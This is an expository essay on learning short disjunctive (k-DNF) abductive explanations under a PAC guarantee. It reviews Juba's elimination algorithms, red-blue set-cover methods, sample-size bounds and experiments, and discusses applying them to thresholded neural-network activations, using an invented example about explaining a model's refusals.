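# Learning short disjunctive explanations of model outputs from partly observed activations

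## Explaining an output by a condition that implies it

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a plausible explanation of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who enters the kitchen in the morning, finds a used plate, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton, and concludes that a housemate had a midnight snack. The evidence does not guarantee this, since a burglar could have eaten the food. Doctors reason the same way from symptoms to a diagnosis.

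The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction". Igor Douven's *Peirce on Abduction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Peirce's schema: a surprising fact C is observed; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce placed abduction at the stage of inquiry where people come up with hypotheses, before they test them. Most philosophers now use the word in a stronger sense, to mean accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do.

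Computer scientists who tried to automate abduction had to decide what makes one explanation more plausible than another. Some counted the literals in each explanation, or assigned each literal a penalty, and preferred the explanation with the lowest total. Others assumed they were given a prior probability for every candidate. Juba (2016), in *Learning Abductive Reasoning Using Random Examples*, objected that good priors are hard to estimate and that penalties on single attributes make sense only in special cases, such as when the attributes are uncorrelated. He proposed learning plausibility from data instead, treating an explanation as more plausible the more often it holds in a sample of concrete cases.

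An investigator might want the same kind of explanation for a neural network's behaviour. If a language model refuses a request, for example, the explanation would be a short condition on the model's internal state under which the model almost always refuses. Juba and his co-authors did not study this problem. Their papers from 2016 to 2018 use cars, birds and students as examples, and none of them runs an algorithm on a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input). Applying their theorems to activations is a further step, and support for the theorems does not automatically extend to it.

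### The learning task

The data are records, which the learning literature calls examples. Each one assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every one of n features. The examples come independently from one unknown probability distribution D, which can be any distribution at all. The learner also receives a query c, the condition to explain, and an alphabet A, the set of features that an explanation may mention. It then looks for a condition h over A that meets two requirements:

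- Pr[c | h] ≥ 1 − ε: among the cases where h holds, c fails in at most a fraction ε of them. This fraction is the error rate of h.
- Pr[h] ≥ μ: h holds in at least a fraction μ of all cases. This fraction is the plausibility of h.

In Juba's main example, the query is that someone has turned the key of a car and the engine is not running. A suitable h is "the key is turned and there is no gas in the tank". This condition is uncommon but does occur, and the engine is never running when it holds. Juba, Li and Miller (2018) illustrate the need for the plausibility requirement in *Learning Abduction under Partial Observability* with the condition "a comet hits the car". It also implies that the engine is not running, but nobody would want it as a diagnosis.

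No finite sample can determine the two probabilities exactly, so the guarantee follows a form Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, now called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Juba's definition assumes that some condition h\* in the permitted class has Pr[c | h\*] = 1 and Pr[h\*] ≥ μ. The learner must then return an h with error rate at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples. "Approximately" refers to the allowed error ε, and "probably" to the allowed chance δ of failing because of an unlucky sample. The running time may grow only polynomially in n, 1/μ, 1/ε and 1/δ.

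The general definition requires little plausibility of the returned h, which need only hold with probability on the order of ((1 − ε)μ/n)^d for some constant d. This can be far below μ. Juba chose such a weak requirement because it makes a negative result stronger, by showing that even this much is infeasible for a class of conditions. His positive result reaches plausibility μ itself.

The assumption that a perfect h\* exists is often unrealistic. Juba points out that if 99.99% of birds fly, then "it is a bird" is a good explanation of "it flies", yet a learner that requires a perfect condition will reject it after seeing one penguin. In the exception-tolerant version of the task, the learner must return a condition with error rate at most αε\*, where ε\* is the lowest error rate of any permitted condition with plausibility at least μ, and α is called the blow-up factor. This is surely the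 relevant version for the behaviour of a large model, since a rule with no exceptions would be surprising.

Juba also distinguishes proper from improper learning. A proper learner must return a condition of the promised class, while an improper learner may return any rule that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The difference matters to someone who wants to read the rule and not just use it for predictions, because an improper learner could meet the numerical requirements with a rule as opaque as the network under study.

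### An invented example, and the form of the explanations

Suppose an investigator runs a language model on 1,000 prompts and records whether it refuses each one. The query c is "the model refuses". The investigator also computes four features from the activations on each prompt: W (the prompt mentions a weapon), I (it requests instructions), S (it mentions self-harm) and F (it has a fictional framing). This example and its numbers are invented.

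A literal is a feature or its negation, such as W or ¬F. A term is an AND of literals, such as W ∧ I. A k-DNF (DNF stands for "disjunctive normal form") is an OR of terms, each with at most k literals, where k is a small fixed number. The candidate explanation of the refusals is the 2-DNF

(W ∧ I) ∨ S.

In ordinary words, the condition is that the prompt mentions a weapon and asks for instructions, or that it mentions self-harm. Longer conditions are just as easy to read. Juba and colleagues imagine a lecturer who wonders why students don't attend, and offer a 2-DNF with three terms: the student has dropped the class, or does very well and is not interested, or has a class at 8 a.m. and sleeps until 11.

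The OR lets one explanation cover cases that have little in common, as refusals about weapons and refusals about self-harm may. It also matters for computation, because finding a single long AND appears to be intractable. Later work has kept the restriction. *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) reviews research on conditional learning, which aims to find a part of the data on which some simple predictor does well, and attributes the use of k-DNFs to describe that part to this intractability.

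The bound k limits the length of each term but not the number of terms. With n features there are 2n literals, so for k = 2 there are 2n + 2n(2n − 1)/2 possible terms. Four features give 36 terms, including a few contradictory ones such as W ∧ ¬W. With 16,000 features there are about half a billion, and k = 3 raises that to more than five trillion. A running time that is polynomial for fixed k can therefore still be impractical when there are many features.

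In the invented data the model refuses 120 of the 1,000 prompts, and five conditions compare as follows.

| Condition | Prompts where it holds | Refusals among them | Plausibility | Error rate | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 200 | 62 | 20% | 69% | 52% |
| W ∧ I | 60 | 57 | 6% | 5% | 48% |
| S | 50 | 50 | 5% | 0% | 42% |
| (W ∧ I) ∨ S | 100 | 97 | 10% | 3% | 81% |
| (W ∧ I ∧ ¬F) ∨ S | 95 | 95 | 9.5% | 0% | 79% |

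The counts for W ∧ I and S add up to 110 because ten prompts satisfy both. In all three exceptions to (W ∧ I) ∨ S, the prompt has a fictional framing and the model answered it. Adding ¬F removes these exceptions, but it produces a term with three literals and slightly lowers the plausibility. Whether this explanation is better depends on the k, ε and μ that the investigator fixed beforehand.

### The same task as a prediction problem

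Neither requirement refers to causes or mechanisms. Zhang, Mathew and Juba (2017) state in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning to Perform Exception-Tolerant Abduction* that the task is formally equivalent to finding a prediction rule. Suppose we predict "refusal" whenever h holds and make no prediction otherwise. The rule's precision, the fraction of its predictions that are correct, is 1 minus the error rate. Its rate of positive predictions, the fraction of cases in which it predicts a refusal, is the plausibility.

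One might object that plausibility ought to be measured among the refusals: given that the model refused, how likely is it that h held? In prediction terms this is the recall of the rule, the last column of the table. Juba shows in an appendix that the choice hardly matters. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr[h | c] · Pr[c] = Pr[h and c] = Pr[c | h] · Pr[h].

If the error rate of h is at most ε, the right-hand side lies between (1 − ε)Pr[h] and Pr[h]. Pr[c] is constant because the query is fixed, so among conditions that meet this error bound, the one with the highest plausibility has at least 1 − ε times the highest recall. In the invented data, recall is 0.97 × 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.81.

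Ordinary accuracy would be the wrong measure here. A rule that never predicts a refusal is right on 88% of the prompts, since the model answers 880 of them, but its plausibility is zero and it explains nothing. The rule (W ∧ I) ∨ S misses 23 refusals, but this does not lower its precision, because an explanation only has to be a sufficient condition and other conditions may also produce refusals.

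The equivalence also shows that this is a weak notion of explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven distinguishes induction from abduction by its appeal only to frequencies, and by that test Juba's task is induction. Douven also says that hardly any philosopher of science now thinks entailment is enough for explanation. Juba and colleagues describe the results only as candidate hypotheses for further investigation, which is close to what Peirce meant by abduction.

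### From activations to true-or-false features

Activations are real numbers, but the theory requires bits. The simplest way to convert them is to threshold a single unit, so that the feature is 1 if the activation exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. Sometimes this gives a feature with an obvious meaning. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code with almost all weights forced to zero. In one model they found a "quote detector" that was positive on both single and double opening quotation marks, and a second unit that was positive on the double mark and negative on the single one. Thresholding these units at zero gives two readable features. This works less well in ordinary models, because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

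A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce a model's activation vector after passing it through a much wider layer in which only a few entries may be nonzero. Each entry of the wide layer serves as a candidate feature, and many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons.

A language model has separate activations at every token (a word or piece of a word), but "the model refuses" concerns the whole prompt, so the values also need to be pooled across tokens. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemma 2 models on texts, summed each autoencoder feature over all the tokens, and set the result to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these bits for tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic language. It did better than classifiers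 trained on the model's last-token activations or on word frequencies. A good deal of information therefore survives the conversion to bits, but a short k-DNF might not be able to use it, since a logistic regression can add up small contributions from thousands of bits.

The third source of features is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict a human-supplied label, such as "this prompt mentions a weapon". Thresholding its output gives a feature that already has a name, like W, I, S and F in the example. But probes make mistakes, so W = 1 means only that the weapon probe came out positive. A low error rate for (W ∧ I) ∨ S is likewise a fact about the probes' outputs, not necessarily about what the prompts contain.

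### What a threshold throws away

Thresholding an activation to a single bit discards its magnitude, which some models use. In another circuit that Gao and colleagues traced, the model has to close a list with one or two brackets. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and writes the result to a single channel, where a larger value means deeper nesting. Two layers later, another head effectively applies a threshold that only nested lists pass. The investigator's bit keeps the information that matters for this output if it thresholds the depth channel at the same point as the model, but not otherwise.

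A bit can have a misleading label even when it is cut at the right threshold. The signal is an average, so it fades as the text gets longer, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model fails to close long nested lists properly. A bit cut at the model's threshold would still match the output when this happens, but the label "the list is nested" would not.

With sparse autoencoders, the problem comes from weak activations. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) shows a feature of a small language model whose activations in the top 70% of its range occur inside Python documentation strings, while its weaker activations occur in all sorts of text. If "active" means "above zero", the bit doesn't distinguish the two. Gallifant and colleagues sum activations over tokens before thresholding, which adds another ambiguity, because eleven activations of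 0.1 and one activation of 1.1 produce the same bit.

Another option is to train the features to be binary from the start. Quirke and colleagues did this, and the average feature became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse. Some of the new features were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were mostly uninterpretable. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary continuous features were slightly more interpretable. They suspect that information previously carried by weak activations had moved into the high-frequency features. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different training objective and reports no significant difference in reconstruction loss from its baselines, and no large group of dense features. How much is lost by making features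 binary seems to depend on how they are trained, and neither study measured how much is lost by thresholding a continuous feature after training.

The investigator can partly remedy this within the logic by entering one unit several times with different cuts, say "above 1" and "above 3". A term such as (above 1) ∧ ¬(above 3) then picks out a middle range. Each extra cut enlarges the alphabet, and a range uses two of the k literals.

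### What the alphabet must leave out

In the car example, Juba removes "engine running" from the alphabet. Otherwise the learner could return the query as its own explanation, with an error rate of zero and the highest plausibility possible for an error-free condition. Zhang and colleagues suggest allowing only attributes that take their values before those in the query.

For a language model, the obvious things to exclude are the words of the reply and the final output scores from which the model picks its next token. Near-copies of these are harder to spot. In the bracket circuit, the thresholding head writes to a channel that Gao and colleagues label "nested list close", which is positive only when the model is about to close a nested list. That channel would score almost perfectly as an explanation of why the model printed two brackets, but the reader would learn almost nothing from it.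 The depth channel, two layers earlier, is more informative, and the open-bracket signals that feed it are more informative still.

The order of the layers gives a rough substitute for "before", but there is no natural cut-off, because the network computes each layer from earlier ones and a decision to refuse may form gradually. The investigator has to choose a cut-off, for instance by using only features from the first half of the layers at the prompt tokens, and report it with the result.

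An investigator cannot detect a bad choice of features from the scores. Suppose someone adds a late-layer feature R to the invented example, and R is 1 on exactly the 120 prompts the model goes on to refuse. R has an error rate of 0% and a plausibility of 12%, compared with 3% and 10% for (W ∧ I) ∨ S. R is the better explanation by both of the task's criteria, so the investigator has to exclude it before the learning starts.

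## Finding explanations when every feature is recorded

Suppose the investigator has recorded every feature on every prompt, and some k-DNF over the alphabet implies the query c without exception. Juba showed that a simple algorithm then solves the task. It starts with the OR of all terms with at most k literals and goes through the examples one by one. It deletes terms only when c is false in an example, removing every term that is true in that example because those terms do not imply c. After the last example, it returns the OR of the remaining terms.

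Juba credits the idea to John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 described essentially this way of ruling out hypotheses. In a 1984 paper, Valiant analysed the same elimination procedure as a way to learn an OR of single literals.

The invented refusal data has four features, so for k = 2 the algorithm starts with 36 terms. Each prompt makes four literals true, and therefore six pairs of literals, so each answered prompt rules out up to ten terms. Any one of the three exceptions noted earlier deletes W ∧ I, while S has no exceptions and survives. For k = 3, W ∧ I ∧ ¬F also survives, so the output covers at least the 95 prompts in the last row of the earlier table.

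### Why the returned rule works

Juba proves (Theorem 2) that, given enough examples, the returned condition h has plausibility at least μ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error rate of at most ε.

Let h\* be an explanation with no exceptions and plausibility at least μ. In every example where c is false, h\* is also false, and so are all its terms, since h\* is an OR. The algorithm deletes only terms that are true in some example where c is false, so it never deletes a term of h\*. The returned h therefore contains every term of h\*, so it is true whenever h\* is true and has plausibility at least μ.

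The remaining worry is that h also contains bad terms which the sample happened not to expose. Call a k-DNF bad if its plausibility is at least μ but its error rate is above ε. For a bad g,

Pr[g and not c] = Pr[g] · Pr[not c | g] > με,

so each new example has a chance of more than με of being a case where g holds and c fails. The algorithm can return g only if none of the m examples is such a case, and the probability of that is at most (1 − με)^m, which is at most e^(−μεm).

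This covers one bad formula, but there may be many. If N is the number of possible terms, then there are at most 2^N different k-DNFs, since each term is either in or out. By the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities), the chance that any bad formula escapes is at most 2^N · e^(−μεm). This is no more than δ once

m ≥ (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (με).

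The argument holds for any distribution D, so the features can be correlated in any way. This matters for activations, where many features are near-duplicates.

### The cost in examples

The number of terms N enters the bound directly. With μ = ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives the following figures.

| Features | k | Possible terms | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 57,000 |
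| 100 | 2 | 20,100 | 5.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 556,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.0 million | 5.5 × 10^8 |
| 16,000 | 2 | 512 million | 1.4 × 10^11 |

Half a billion prompts is a lot to run through a language model to explain one kind of output, and most investigators could not run 140 billion. Accepting a higher risk of failure barely reduces the number of prompts needed, because for 1,000 features and k = 2, ln(1/δ) is 3, while N ln 2 is about 1.4 million.

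These figures are sufficient for every distribution and every query, but a particular problem may need far fewer examples. For instance, when a perfect explanation with only a few terms exists, the number of examples statistically necessary grows with the logarithm of n, although elimination does not search for such short formulas.

An investigator can also run the algorithm on a smaller sample and test the resulting rule on fresh prompts. Testing one fixed rule takes relatively few prompts. If the rule holds on 5% of prompts, then 20,000 fresh prompts contain about 1,000 where it holds, which is enough to measure an error rate near 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. A rule learned from the smaller sample may fail this test, whereas the theorem gives advance assurance that a rule learned from the full sample will pass.

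### A broad rule, and terms that never occurred

Elimination keeps every term that the data has not ruled out, so its output is the broadest k-DNF that is never true in a sampled case where c is false. This makes the plausibility guarantee simple, but it can also make the output unreadable. If a three-term explanation exists, the output will include those three terms, but it may also include hundreds of thousands of others, with nothing to distinguish the three from the rest.

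Some of the surviving terms have no evidence behind them. In the car example, Juba imagines that "the wiper fluid is low and the tire pressure is not OK" never happened in the sample. We wouldn't expect this to explain why the engine isn't running, but the algorithm keeps the term because no case in the sample rules it out.

Rare features make this problem much worse. Suppose there are 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, each active on 1% of prompts, independently of each other and of whether the model refuses. Any two features are both active on one prompt in 10,000. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the 499,500 pairs never occur together, so around 450,000 worthless terms survive. A new prompt contains about 50 active pairs on average, most of which never occurred in the sample. The returned rule therefore holds on almost every new prompt, and its error rate is close to 88%, the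 share of prompts that the model answers. Theorem 2 still holds, because it requires far more than 1,000 prompts.

Juba suggests also deleting any term that was never true in the sample. This may delete some rare terms of h\* too, but his analysis bounds the loss. A term that is true with probability above με/N will almost certainly be true at least once in a large enough sample, and all the rarer terms of h\* together account for at most με. The plausibility of the result is then at least (1 − ε)μ. The sample now needs (N/με) · ln(2N/δ) examples, or about 1.5 × 10^10 for 1,000 features and k = 2, which is about 26 times the earlier figure.

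This clean-up doesn't solve the problem on a small sample either. In the sparse-feature example, if the model refuses 12% of prompts, about 5,500 pairs will by chance have occurred only in refused prompts, so they will pass both tests even though they are useless as explanations.

### Explaining one given input

The investigator often wants to know why the model refused one particular prompt. Juba calls the corresponding task precondition search. The learner receives a query c and one example x\*, and must return a condition that is true of x\* and meets the usual requirements on error rate and plausibility.

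Without the plausibility requirement, the task would be trivial and useless, since a condition that lists every detail of x\* holds for x\* and perhaps for nothing else. This is an old difficulty in the philosophy of probability, known as the reference class problem. To estimate how likely something is in a given case, one has to decide which other cases count as similar. A very narrow class contains too few cases to learn from.

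Elimination already solves precondition search for k-DNFs. Its output contains the terms of every exception-free explanation, so if any such explanation is true of x\*, the output is too. The investigator runs the algorithm once, then checks which surviving terms are true of the prompt. For a refused prompt about self-harm in the invented data, these terms would include S.

If no surviving term is true of x\*, then no k-DNF over the alphabet explains x\* without exceptions, whatever the sample size. For example, a refused prompt might mention a weapon, ask for instructions and not mention self-harm. For k = 2, the term W ∧ I has been eliminated, and quite possibly none of the remaining terms is true of the prompt. If so, an explanation needs longer terms, other features or some tolerance for exceptions.

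However, the guarantees on error and plausibility apply to the whole disjunction. The one or two terms that are true of x\* could be rare or unreliable on their own, so an investigator who quotes them as the explanation should count, for each term, how often it held and how often the model refused when it held.

Juba also uses the task to compare conflicting conclusions. Suppose x\* describes Tweety, who is a bird and a penguin. "Bird" supports the conclusion that Tweety flies, and "penguin" supports the opposite. A further search among the birds in the sample finds "penguin" as a condition for not flying, but no condition for flying exists among the penguins. This is a reason to prefer the conclusion that Tweety does not fly.

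### Tolerating exceptions one term at a time

Strict elimination deletes a good term after a single exception, so one penguin is enough to delete "it is a bird". For the exception-tolerant task, where the best error rate ε\* is above zero, Juba's tolerant elimination deletes a term only if the term is true and c is false in more than 8με\*m of the m examples.

The constant 8 leaves a margin on both sides. If the best explanation h\* has plausibility between μ/4 and 4μ, then it is wrong in at most a fraction 4με\* of all cases, and so is each of its terms. In a large enough sample, chance is very unlikely to push any of these terms over the limit of 8με\*, so the terms of h\* are kept. Terms that are wrong in 16με\* of all cases or more are also very unlikely to stay under the limit, so with high probability every remaining term is wrong in at most 16με\* of cases.

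But up to N terms may survive, and each may be wrong in different cases, so together they can be wrong in a fraction of cases as large as 16Nμε\*. Dividing by the plausibility, which is at least μ/4, bounds the error rate by 64Nε\*. Since N is of order n^k, the blow-up factor is too.

Juba illustrates this with a car described by about 100 terms and a best explanation that fails 0.1% of the time, and arrives at an error rate of about 10%. This calculation omits the constant factor of 64, which raises the bound to 640%, too high to rule out any error rate. For 1,000 features and k = 2, the guarantee is informative only if the best explanation fails in fewer than one case in 128 million.

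The algorithm needs far fewer examples than before because it evaluates each term separately instead of considering all 2^N formulas. With μ = ε\* = δ = 0.05, about 5,300 examples are enough for the argument about individual terms to hold. The method also needs a value for μ. Juba guesses 1/4, runs the algorithm, and checks whether the returned rule holds at least half as often as the guess. If it doesn't, the procedure repeats with a quarter of the previous guess.

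The invented data shows a further weakness. With 1,000 prompts, μ = 0.1 and ε\* = 0.03, the allowance is 24 answered prompts per term. W is true in 138 answered prompts and is removed, while W ∧ I is true in only three and is kept, which is what the investigator wants. But because the allowance is a count rather than a rate, a term that holds on 20 prompts, all of which the model answered, is also kept, even though it is wrong every time. With thousands of rare features, there could be a huge number of such terms.

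### Choosing terms by what they cost

Zhang and colleagues reduced the blow-up factor from the order of n^k to the order of √(n^k), ignoring logarithms, by treating the choice of terms as a covering problem. Every example gets a blue element, and examples where c is false also get a red one. Each possible term becomes a set containing the elements of all the examples where the term is true. The aim is to choose sets that together cover at least a fraction μ of the blue elements, with the smallest possible ratio of covered red elements to covered blue ones. The covered fraction of blue elements is the explanation's plausibility in the sample, and the red-to-blue ratio is its error rate.

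Computer scientists call this partial red-blue set cover, "partial" because some blue elements may stay uncovered. A natural greedy algorithm gives each term a weight equal to the number of red elements it contains, then repeatedly adds the term with the lowest weight per newly covered blue element. If 500 of the chosen terms contain the same red element, the algorithm counts that element 500 times, although the finished rule makes only one mistake there. It may therefore reject a group of terms that have high weights individually but share most of their errors.

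The remedy, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a 2007 algorithm by David Peleg, is to ignore the most widely shared errors while choosing terms. For a given number X, the algorithm does the following:

1. It discards every term that contains more than X red elements, and gives up on this X if the remaining terms cannot cover enough blue ones.
2. It sets aside every red element that belongs to more than Y of the remaining terms. These are the high-degree red elements.
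3. It runs the greedy algorithm with costs based on the red elements that are left.
4. It puts the high-degree red elements back and calculates the true error rate of the result.

It repeats this for every X from 1 up to the number of red elements and keeps the rule with the lowest error rate. The reason for step 2 is that a rule with many terms will probably make the widely shared errors anyway, so those errors don't help much in choosing between terms.

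The square root comes from the choice of Y. Let d be the number of terms, let n be the number of blue elements to cover, and let H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is roughly the logarithm of n. Zhang and colleagues set Y = √(d/H). After step 2, no remaining red element belongs to more than Y terms, so double counting inflates the count of red elements by at most a factor of Y. The greedy method adds at most another factor of 3H. The low-degree errors are therefore at most 3HY = 3√(dH) times those of the best cover.

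The final count must also include the errors that the algorithm set aside, which are the high-degree elements. Each of the d terms contains at most X red elements, so there are at most dX memberships in total. Each high-degree element accounts for more than Y of them, so there are at most dX/Y = X√(dH) high-degree elements. When X equals the largest number of red elements in any term of the best cover, the best cover makes at least X errors. The high-degree elements then add at most √(dH) times the best cover's errors, which brings the total factor to 4√(dH).

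Zhang and colleagues extend this bound from the sample to new cases by showing that, with enough examples, the sample gives good estimates for all k-DNFs at once. The number of examples required is again of the order of n^k/(με\*), and it also grows as the allowed shortfall in plausibility below μ shrinks.

For 1,000 features and k = 2, √d is about 1,400, and the constant and the logarithm raise the blow-up factor to the tens of thousands. This is far better than 128 million, but it still guarantees nothing when the best rule has an error rate of 1%, so only experiments can justify using the method on a problem of that size.

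Zhang and colleagues give an example with seven events, where the query is that someone's clothes are wet. The features are whether it was raining, whether the person slept well, and whether they were inside. With μ = 6/7, X = 2 and single literals as terms, the method may return "raining or not inside". This explanation holds in six events and is wrong in three of them. No explanation with that plausibility can be wrong in fewer, because clothes were wet in only three events.

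The same seven events also show that a small sample provides little evidence. Strict elimination would return "did not sleep well" because it holds in only two events and is right both times.

### Experiments on artificial data

Because the guarantees are so loose, Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on synthetic data. In the first experiment, they made sure a good k-DNF existed by planting one. They picked random k-DNFs over 100 attributes, with six terms for k = 1 and sixteen for k = 2, and sampled cases so that the planted formula held 15% of the time. The query agreed with the formula except for random noise in 5% of cases. They used ten planted formulas for each k, training each algorithm on 50,000 examples and testing it on another 50,000. They gave tolerant elimination the true noise rate and the covering algorithm the true fraction of cases to explain.

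| Algorithm | Error rate, k = 1 | Error rate, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant elimination | 5.99% ± 0.34 | 5.92% ± 0.30 |
| Covering algorithm | 6.00% ± 0.35 | 5.85% ± 0.37 |

Both algorithms came within about a percentage point of the noise rate. The blow-up was around 1.2, whereas the theory for tolerant elimination allows a factor of more than a million at k = 2. Worst-case bounds can therefore be far too pessimistic, but this was an easy problem, with independent noise, a formula of exactly the right kind, and a hint for each algorithm.

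The second experiment removed the first two of these advantages. The query c was now a linear threshold rule, which is true when a weighted sum of the attributes is at least zero. The weights were random and could be positive or negative. No k-DNF approximates such rules well. For k = 1 and k = 2, there were 100 attributes, with 10,000 training and 7,500 test examples. For k = 3, Zhang and colleagues used only 20 attributes, with 6,000 training and 4,500 test examples, because the number of terms grows quickly with k. They ran the covering algorithm to look for rules that hold in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of cases, and ran tolerant elimination with various error targets.

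Tolerant elimination had an error rate of about 50% throughout. The query was true in about half of all cases, so a rule that is always true would have done as well. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the fixed allowance. Many literals have similar weights and therefore similar error rates, so either very few or very many fall within a given allowance. Each extra literal makes the rule true in half of the cases where it was false.

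The covering algorithm did substantially better than tolerant elimination, and its error rate fell as the required plausibility fell. The same was true of a much simpler baseline that sorts the terms by error rate and adds them in order until the rule covers enough cases. The covering algorithm was slightly but consistently better than this baseline at intermediate levels of plausibility, and no better at the extremes. Most of the improvement over tolerant elimination therefore seems to come from being able to stop at a chosen plausibility, and only a little from the careful treatment of shared errors.

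The second experiment is probably more relevant to neural networks, because they compute weighted sums at every layer and a refusal may well depend on many weak signals that add up. If so, an investigator can expect a k-DNF to reliably explain at most a fraction of the refusals.

### Explaining unusual webcam images

Zhang's master's thesis adds a test on real data, which Qi, Arfin and colleagues published in 2018 in *Anomaly Explanation Using Metadata*. The test is a useful parallel to the neural-network case because an algorithm produced the query. The images came from four webcams, with between 73,847 and 131,873 images each. The researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to summarise what each camera normally shows, and labelled the 3% of images that fitted this summary worst as anomalies. The task was to explain the label "anomaly" using the weather, the phase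 of daylight, weekends and holidays, and the objects that Google's image-recognition service detected in the picture. This gave 195 to 335 attributes per camera.

The clearest result came from a camera overlooking a pond. When the researchers asked for a rule that held on 0.3% of images, or about a tenth of the anomalies, the covering algorithm returned four terms:

("panorama" ∧ "winter") ∨ ("community" ∧ "frost") ∨ ("rain and snow" ∧ "holiday") ∨ ("branch" ∧ "dry").

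The four-term rule had an error rate of 1.5% on held-out images. Its first term alone held on 0.2% of images and made almost no errors. But these rates are based on few images. Each test set had about 41,000 images, and the four-term rule held on roughly 120 of them. A rule for a theme-park camera held on 0.1% of images and had an error rate of 2.2%, or about one wrong image in 44.

Asking for more coverage made the rules both worse and longer. At 0.5% coverage the pond rule had 36 terms and an error rate of 5.8%, and the theme-park rules for 0.3% to 0.5% had between 84 and 98 terms. Beyond that, errors rose steeply:

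| Camera | Images | Error rate at 1% coverage | Error rate at 3% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 123,886 | 14% | 41% |
| Theme park | 131,873 | 39% | 77% |
| Mono Lake | 75,453 | 76% | 85% |
| Toledo highway | 73,847 | 86% | 91% |

A rule that always holds would have an error rate of 97% here. Tolerant elimination had error rates between 92% and 98% on every camera, so it had again learned almost nothing. Qi and colleagues report that it could not eliminate enough terms. A random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees and is hard to read, did much better than the covering algorithm when it had to find a large share of the anomalies. When only a small share was required, the two performed similarly, and the covering algorithm's readable rule did better on the pond camera.

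The quality of the attributes limited the results. The image-recognition service labelled a truck on the Toledo highway a "jet aircraft", and "ice boat" appeared among the labels for the pond. When Qi and colleagues left out the image labels, one of the baselines could still predict the anomalies, but the human-readable methods could not. The remaining attributes evidently contained the information, but it was spread across them in a way that short terms could not capture.

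Running time also limited the researchers, who found it difficult to go beyond k = 2 even with a few hundred attributes. Handling several thousand activation features would be harder still, so the investigator would have to reduce their number before starting.

### Results since 2017

Exceptions also make it harder to explain one given input, x\*. Strict elimination handles this automatically, but a covering algorithm may return a rule that is false of x\*. *More Accurate Learning of k-DNF Reference Classes* (Juba and Li, 2020) shows why adding one more term that is true of x\* can fail to produce a good rule. Suppose the greedy algorithm has covered 10 elements with a total weight of 10, while another cover would have reached 100 elements with a total weight of 70. If the only term that covers x\* has a weight of 10,000 and covers nothing else, adding it raises the average weight per element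 to 910 for the small cover but only about 100 for the large one. When covering x\* requires a high-weight term, a good solution has to use a broader rule to keep the average low.

Their algorithm therefore starts from each term that is true of x\* in turn, greedily adds terms until the rule is plausible enough, and keeps adding them as long as the error rate does not rise. The blow-up is again of the order of √(n^k), up to logarithmic factors. They also give a version for short formulas, where the blow-up depends on the number of terms instead.

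Juba and Li then explained the outputs of three trained classifiers, one of them a small neural network with two layers of 50 units. The classifiers labelled loans as good or bad from 36 true-or-false attributes, and for each loan in a validation set the algorithm looked for a 3-DNF that was true of that loan and implied the classifier's label. For comparison they used LIME, which fits a simple model in the neighbourhood of one input, and Anchors, which searches for a single AND. On the neural network the results were:

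| Method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 95.6% | 7.6% |
| LIME | 79.6% | 17.3% |
| 3-DNF | 83.5% | 21% |

The 3-DNFs beat LIME on both measures. They covered nearly three times as many cases as Anchors, but their error rate was 16.5%, compared with 4.4% for Anchors. Anchors therefore did better here at finding a condition under which the output almost always follows, although it has no comparable theoretical guarantee. Juba and Li also report that their single-threaded program took about two days to compute an explanation on this data, which has 36 attributes and 5,635 training examples. The attributes describe the loans, so the experiment explains a network's output by its inputs, not its internal activations.

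Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023), in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*, have since lowered the approximation factor for the covering problem from about the square root of the number of sets to about its cube root. Their algorithm also works when some blue elements may stay uncovered. It minimises the number of red elements covered for a fixed number of blue ones, whereas abduction minimises the ratio of red to blue. To apply it to abduction, an investigator could run the algorithm for every number of blue elements from μm upwards and keep the rule with the best ratio. This would suggest a blow-up of order n^(k/3), up to logarithms, though this is an inference from their theorem and they do not state it as a result about abduction.

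The new bound may also be no improvement for problems of moderate size. With 1,000 features and k = 2, it replaces a factor of 1,400 with the cube root of the number of terms, which is 126. But its logarithmic factors are larger, and for a million examples they multiply to about a thousand. Unless the unstated constant is very small, the older bound is still better at this size.

There is some evidence that the approximation factor cannot fall much further. Chlamtáč and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm for red-blue set cover can achieve a factor better than roughly the fourth root of the number of sets, assuming a conjecture about how hard it is to detect dense regions in random hypergraphs. Their result is for arbitrary collections of sets, but the sets that come from ANDs of two or three literals have more structure, which a better algorithm might exploit.

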